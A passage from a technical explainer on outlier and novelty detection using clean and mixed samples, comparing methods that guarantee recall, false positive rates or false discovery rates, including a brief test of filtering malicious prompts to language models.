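| Classifier trained to distinguish the two samples | 91% | 100% |
| CoLOR | 98% | 100% |

The ordinary classifier is as good as CoLOR until the nominal data shifts. CoLOR's advantage was smaller on two other datasets. CoLOR averaged 77% on the CIFAR-100 photographs and 79% on Amazon product reviews, while the best competing method averaged 76% on each.

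None of these methods lets the user choose a recall level, but she could use their scores in Algorithm 1 if she computes the threshold from items the model did not train on. Better scores would reduce the error from shifted nominals, because Δ cannot exceed the share of deployed nominals above the threshold. If that share is 0.5% and α is 0.10, the estimated miss rate is at most 4.5 points too low. She cannot confirm the 0.5% from the clean sample, which does not contain the changed nominals, so she would need an expert to check some of the deployment alarms and count the false ones.

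## How guarantees on recall differ from guarantees on false alarms

Checking alarms shows how many are false, but not how many aliens were missed. Most methods that use a clean and a mixed sample therefore guarantee limits on false alarms. Some limit the false positive rate and others limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false, but neither limit guarantees a minimum recall.

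The next table shows three hypothetical alarm systems for the same 1,000 items, of which 100 are aliens. Each system meets the guarantee in its row.

| Promise | Aliens flagged | Nominals flagged | Recall | False positive rate | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of at least 95% | 95 | 720 | 95% | 80% | 88% |
| False positive rate of at most 5% | 5 | 45 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
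| False discovery rate of at most 10% | 9 | 1 | 9% | 0.1% | 10% |

The system with 95% recall gives the expert 815 items to check. The system with a 5% false positive rate misses 95 aliens, and nine in ten of its alarms are false, because it flags 45 of the 900 nominals but only 5 aliens. The last system wastes almost none of the expert's time but misses 91 aliens.

Limiting false alarms to 10% of all alarms guarantees a low false positive rate only when aliens are rare. If 100 of 1,000 items are aliens, there can be at most 100 true alarms, so a system within the limit can flag at most 11 of the 900 nominals, or 1.2%. If 900 of the items were aliens, a system could flag everything and still meet the limit, with a false positive rate of 100%.

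Only the recall guarantee requires the user to know α. She can count the alarms above the threshold in the mixed sample and use the clean sample to estimate how many are false. But recall also depends on how many aliens fall below the threshold, and to work that out she needs the total number of aliens, which she gets from α.

### Finding the best test without knowing α

She can nevertheless find the rule with the highest recall for a given false positive rate. By a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this rule flags the items for which the ratio of alien density to nominal density, fa/f0, is highest. She has no sample of aliens from which to estimate that ratio, but Blanchard and colleagues point out that dividing the mixture equation by f0 gives

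fm/f0 = (1 − α) + α × fa/f0

The two ratios rise and fall together whenever α is above zero, so the best test of nominal against alien is also the best test of nominal against mixture. She can learn this test by training a classifier on her two samples.

Their Theorem 1 extends this to any fixed class of classifiers that contains a best rule with exactly the permitted false positive rate. Suppose two rules each flag 5% of nominals. On the mixed sample of 1,000 items, the first flags 100 and the second flags 120. Both flag about 45 nominals, so the 20 extra alarms must be for aliens, and the second rule is better whatever α is.

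She cannot tell what recall the better rule achieves. If α is 0.10, the rule's 120 alarms include 75 of 100 aliens, and recall is 75%. If α is 0.20, they include 80 of 200, and recall is 40%. Recall would be 100% if α were 0.074, and 12% if every item were an alien. The samples alone cannot rule out the higher values of α.

With finite samples, the user picks the rule that leaves the fewest mixed items unflagged while flagging few enough clean ones. Theorem 2 bounds how far this rule falls short of the best one. Let V be the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of items that its rules can label in every possible way, and let

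e(n) = √((V ln n + ln(1/δ)) / n)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the false positive rate exceeds its limit by at most a constant times such a term, and the miss rate exceeds the lowest attainable one by at most

(c/α) × (e(n0) + e(nm))

where n0 and nm are the sizes of the clean and mixed samples and c is an unspecified constant. The factor 1/α appears because a rule that leaves an extra 1% of the mixture unflagged, at the same false positive rate, misses an extra 10% of the aliens when α is 0.10. With V at 10, δ at 0.05 and a million items in each sample, the bound is about 0.24c.

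The theorem also bounds the loss in precision, the share of alarms that are true. The factor in this bound is 1 divided by the share of items that the best rule flags. With α at 0.01 and a 5% false positive rate, it is at most about 20, compared with 100 for the miss rate. Recall is therefore harder to learn than precision when aliens are rare.

For most classes of rules, no method can improve on the square-root rate, apart from logarithmic terms. Kalan and Kpotufe (2024) prove this in *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification* for a learner who knows the nominal distribution and has labelled examples of the class to be detected. This learner could create a mixed sample by adding simulated nominals to her labelled examples, so a user with only a mixed sample can do no better. A threshold on a fixed score is an exception. Lowering the threshold never reduces recall, so the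 best choice is the lowest one that the false positive limit allows, and the clean sample is enough to find it.

If the mixed sample contains no aliens, the classifier has nothing to learn and does no better than guessing. Blanchard and colleagues therefore propose adding a small share of artificial items, spread evenly over the range of the data. When there are no real aliens, training on these items makes the classifier flag regions where nominals are sparse.

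### Limiting the share of false alarms

The same idea works for the false discovery rate. Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee*, present a method called AdaDetect, which has these steps:

1. Split the clean sample into a training part and a held-out part.
2. Pool the held-out part with the mixed sample, and train a classifier to distinguish the training part from the pool.
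3. Use the classifier's output to score every item in the pool.
4. At each threshold, estimate the share of alarms that are false.
5. Use the lowest threshold at which this estimate is within the limit.

If there are ℓ held-out clean items and m mixed ones, and c of the former and a of the latter score at or above the threshold, the estimate is

(m/(ℓ + 1)) × (1 + c)/a

For example, with 1,000 items of each kind, a threshold that flags 60 mixed items and five held-out clean ones has an estimated false share of 10%. The classifier has no information about which items in the pool are clean, so it treats held-out nominal items and nominal items from the mixed sample alike. The number of held-out items flagged is therefore a fair guide to the number of false alarms, however poor the classifier is.

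AdaDetect doesn't need α because its estimate treats all 1,000 mixed items as nominal. This makes it only slightly stricter than the limit requires. Marandon and colleagues prove that the false discovery rate is at most the limit times the share of mixed items that are nominal, which is 9% with a limit of 10% and 900 nominals.

They also show that the best score for this purpose ranks items in the same order as fa/f0. Adding clean items to the pool lowers the proportion of aliens but does not change that order.

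Their experiments use the same numbers as the example above, with 1,000 mixed items, 100 aliens and a limit of 10%. The clean sample had 5,000 items. The table shows averages over 100 runs for an Isolation Forest trained only on clean items and for AdaDetect using a random forest.

| Dataset | False discovery rate, clean only | Recall, clean only | False discovery rate, AdaDetect | Recall, AdaDetect |
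|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 10% | 45% | 8% | 99% |
| KDDCup99 | 8% | 56% | 8% | 99% |
| Credit card | 9% | 39% | 9% | 85% |
| Mammography | 5% | 5% | 4% | 48% |
| Musk | 0% | 0% | 3% | 4% |
| MNIST | 0% | 0% | 3% | 3% |

Both methods met their guarantees on every dataset, but recall ranged from 0% to 99%. On MNIST, replacing the random forest with a neural network designed for images raised AdaDetect's recall from 3% to 93%. A user without labels who ran both models could see that the network raised more alarms. If she ran only the random forest, she could not tell whether it had missed the aliens or there were few to find.

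AdaDetect's guarantee covers the batch of mixed items it has scored, whereas Liu and colleagues guarantee recall on future aliens. AdaDetect also limits the share of false alarms only on average, so the share in one batch can be well above the limit. *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain, 2024) gives a bound on this share that holds with high probability for the batch at hand, including when scores are learned in AdaDetect's way. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) gives tighter bounds by simulating how nominal items rank among the clean ones. Both papers' bounds hold at every threshold at once, so the user may look at the results before choosing a threshold.

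### Aliens hidden in the clean sample

Mistakes in the clean data also affect the three guarantees differently. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) warns that a few unnoticed outliers in the reference set can invalidate limits on false alarms or, often, reduce the number of true outliers detected. Suppose 1% of the supposedly clean items are aliens, the detector separates aliens from nominals perfectly, and α is 0.10.

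A user who flags the top 5% of the clean scores now flags only about 4% of nominals, so her threshold is slightly too high. AdaDetect is affected more. At the threshold just below the lowest-scoring alien, it counts 100 alarms in the mixed sample and ten among the held-out points. It therefore estimates that 11% of its alarms are false and rejects the threshold, although all 100 alarms in the mixed sample are true.

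In Algorithm 1 the error goes the other way, preserving recall but increasing false alarms. Subtracting 900 "clean" items removes nine aliens along with 891 nominals, which leaves 91 aliens and nine nominals. Catching 95 of these 100 items requires lowering the threshold until it flags 44% of all nominals.

### Malicious prompts and small clean samples

AdaDetect trains on only part of the clean sample and keeps the rest for comparison, which is wasteful when clean items are scarce. *Full conformal novelty detection* (Lee, Popov and Ren, 2026; first posted January 2025) uses every clean item for both. One version adds a single test item to the clean sample and trains a scoring model on the combined group without labeling which item is new. If the test item is nominal, its score is equally likely to have any rank in the group.

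The procedure uses the scores to compute an *e-value* for each item, a non-negative number that averages at most 1 for nominal items, so a large value is evidence of an alien. Let n be the number of clean items and T a threshold computed from the scores. An item that reaches T gets the e-value (n + 1)/(1 + number of clean items that reach T), and any other item gets zero. With a false discovery limit of 10%, the procedure can flag ten items out of 100 only if each of the ten has an e-value of at least 100. Like AdaDetect, it limits false discoveries without requiring the value of α.

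In simulations with only 150 clean items, the full conformal method had higher recall than methods that split the sample, and AdaDetect had the lowest, so learning from the mixed sample does not always help when data are scarce.

Lee and colleagues also tested the method on malicious prompts to language models. Each trial used 2,000 benign prompts as the clean sample and 100 test prompts, 20 of them malicious. The method could choose among 12 scoring models, which combined three ways of turning text into numbers with four sizes of Isolation Forest. Over 1,000 trials at each limit from 10% to 40%, its recall was close to that of the best single model chosen in hindsight and generally above that of the split-sample methods.

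A filter that flags nine malicious prompts and one benign one meets the 10% limit, even though the other 11 malicious prompts reach the model. The limit suits an auditor who wants a short list of prompts to investigate, but an operator who wants to stop attacks needs a guaranteed minimum recall.

The benign prompts may also come from an unrepresentative group of users. Lee and colleagues extend the guarantee to this case, but whoever applies it has to know how much more or less likely each kind of benign prompt is in deployment than in the sample.

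### Choosing the number of alarms

In *Discovery-Targeted False Discovery Rate Control*, Gao (November 2026) lets the user set a target number of discoveries and computes a false discovery limit to go with it. The method mixes artificial nominal results into the real ones, chooses the limit without looking at which are which, and only then uses those labels to test each item. Raising the limit until enough items qualify would invalidate the guarantee, because the same data would then determine both the limit and the discoveries.

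In one simulation, 200 of 1,000 items were real signals, with scores shifted by two standard deviations, and the target was 100 discoveries. The method made 102.9 discoveries on average and reported an average limit of 16.7%. A list of 100 in this setting contains about 88 real signals, so recall is about 44%. For 95% recall, the list would need about 480 items, and 60% of them would be false. To choose 480 as the target, the user would need to know the number of signals, which again means knowing α.

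### Can both kinds of promise hold?

The mixed sample cannot make both promises attainable if aliens and nominals overlap too much. If R is recall and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are false is

(1 − α)f / ((1 − α)f + αR)

The table shows what is required for 95% recall with at most 10% false alarms. The last column gives the smallest distance between the means of the two sets of scores that meets this target, if both sets are normally distributed with the same standard deviation.

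| α | Highest permissible false positive rate | Distance between means, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10.6% | 2.9 |
| 0.20 | 2.6% | 3.6 |
| 0.10 | 1.2% | 3.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 4.7 |

In the 2022 benchmark tests by Liu and colleagues with α = 0.10, the false positive rate was below 1.2% only on Shuttle, so guarantees on both recall and false alarms were achievable on only one of the eight datasets.

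A better score can reduce false alarms at a given recall, but only up to a limit set by the *total variation distance* between aliens and nominals. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of items. The flagged items are one such set, so recall can exceed the false positive rate by at most this distance. If it is 0.8, every rule with 95% recall flags at least 15% of nominals. With 100 aliens among 1,000 items, such a rule raises at least 135 false alarms and 95 true ones. More data cannot change this limit, but new measurements that distinguish the two groups better could.

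Statisticians have studied the same conflict in large collections of tests. *Optimal Rates and Tradeoffs in Multiple Testing* (2017) gives lower bounds on the sum of the false discovery rate and the corresponding miss rate, and concludes that keeping both low may be impossible unless most signals are large. Nie and Wu (2023), in *Large-scale Multiple Testing*, find the best possible trade-off as the number of tests grows, and show that it depends on whether the limit on false discoveries must hold only on average or with high probability.

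A user who knows α can bound the share of false alarms. Algorithm 1 gives her a threshold with guaranteed recall, the clean sample bounds the false positive rate at that threshold, and the formula above converts that rate into a bound on the share of false alarms. If the bound is too high, she can arrange extra checking. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025) describes this solution for database searches. The search first returns enough records to meet the recall target and then checks each one. If the checker makes no mistakes, the final list has the required recall and no false entries. The insect survey works the same way, with the scientist as the checker.

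### Recent methods that try to limit misses without labels

No method from 2025 or 2026 appears to guarantee a user-chosen recall without labelled aliens, a known α or an assumption that replaces knowing α. Several address closely related problems in different ways.

*Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) uses neither a clean sample nor labels. Its stated goal is a score that ranks all the outliers at the top, so that the ⌈εn⌉ highest-scoring items in a sample of n are exactly the outliers. The user needs to know ε, the alien fraction, to tell where the list of outliers ends. The goal also does not allow for outliers that look normal.

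*Medix* (2025) separates the inliers from the outliers in an unlabelled sample by how each item would change a model during training. Its proof assumes that these changes rarely take extreme values and that the selected set contains exactly as many items as there are inliers, which amounts to knowing α. One step shows that the share of inliers wrongly left out is at most the ratio of outliers to inliers. With 900 inliers (nominals) and 100 outliers (aliens), this bound allows up to 100 nominals to be left out and all 100 aliens to be selected in their place, so it puts no useful limit on missed aliens.

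Other methods use unlabelled data to catch more aliens but guarantee only a limit on false alarms. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) combines a small clean sample with a larger one in which perhaps 5% of items are outliers. In tests on three datasets, including Shuttle, it detected more outliers than using the clean sample alone, with an error rate near the target. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the test items to find values that are unusual only in context, such as a bicycle rental count that would be normal at 8:00 but not at another hour. Its guarantee assumes that the context, here the hour, has the same distribution in both samples.

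A user could also run Algorithm 1 with a recent estimate of α, but recall would depend on the estimator's assumption about the aliens.
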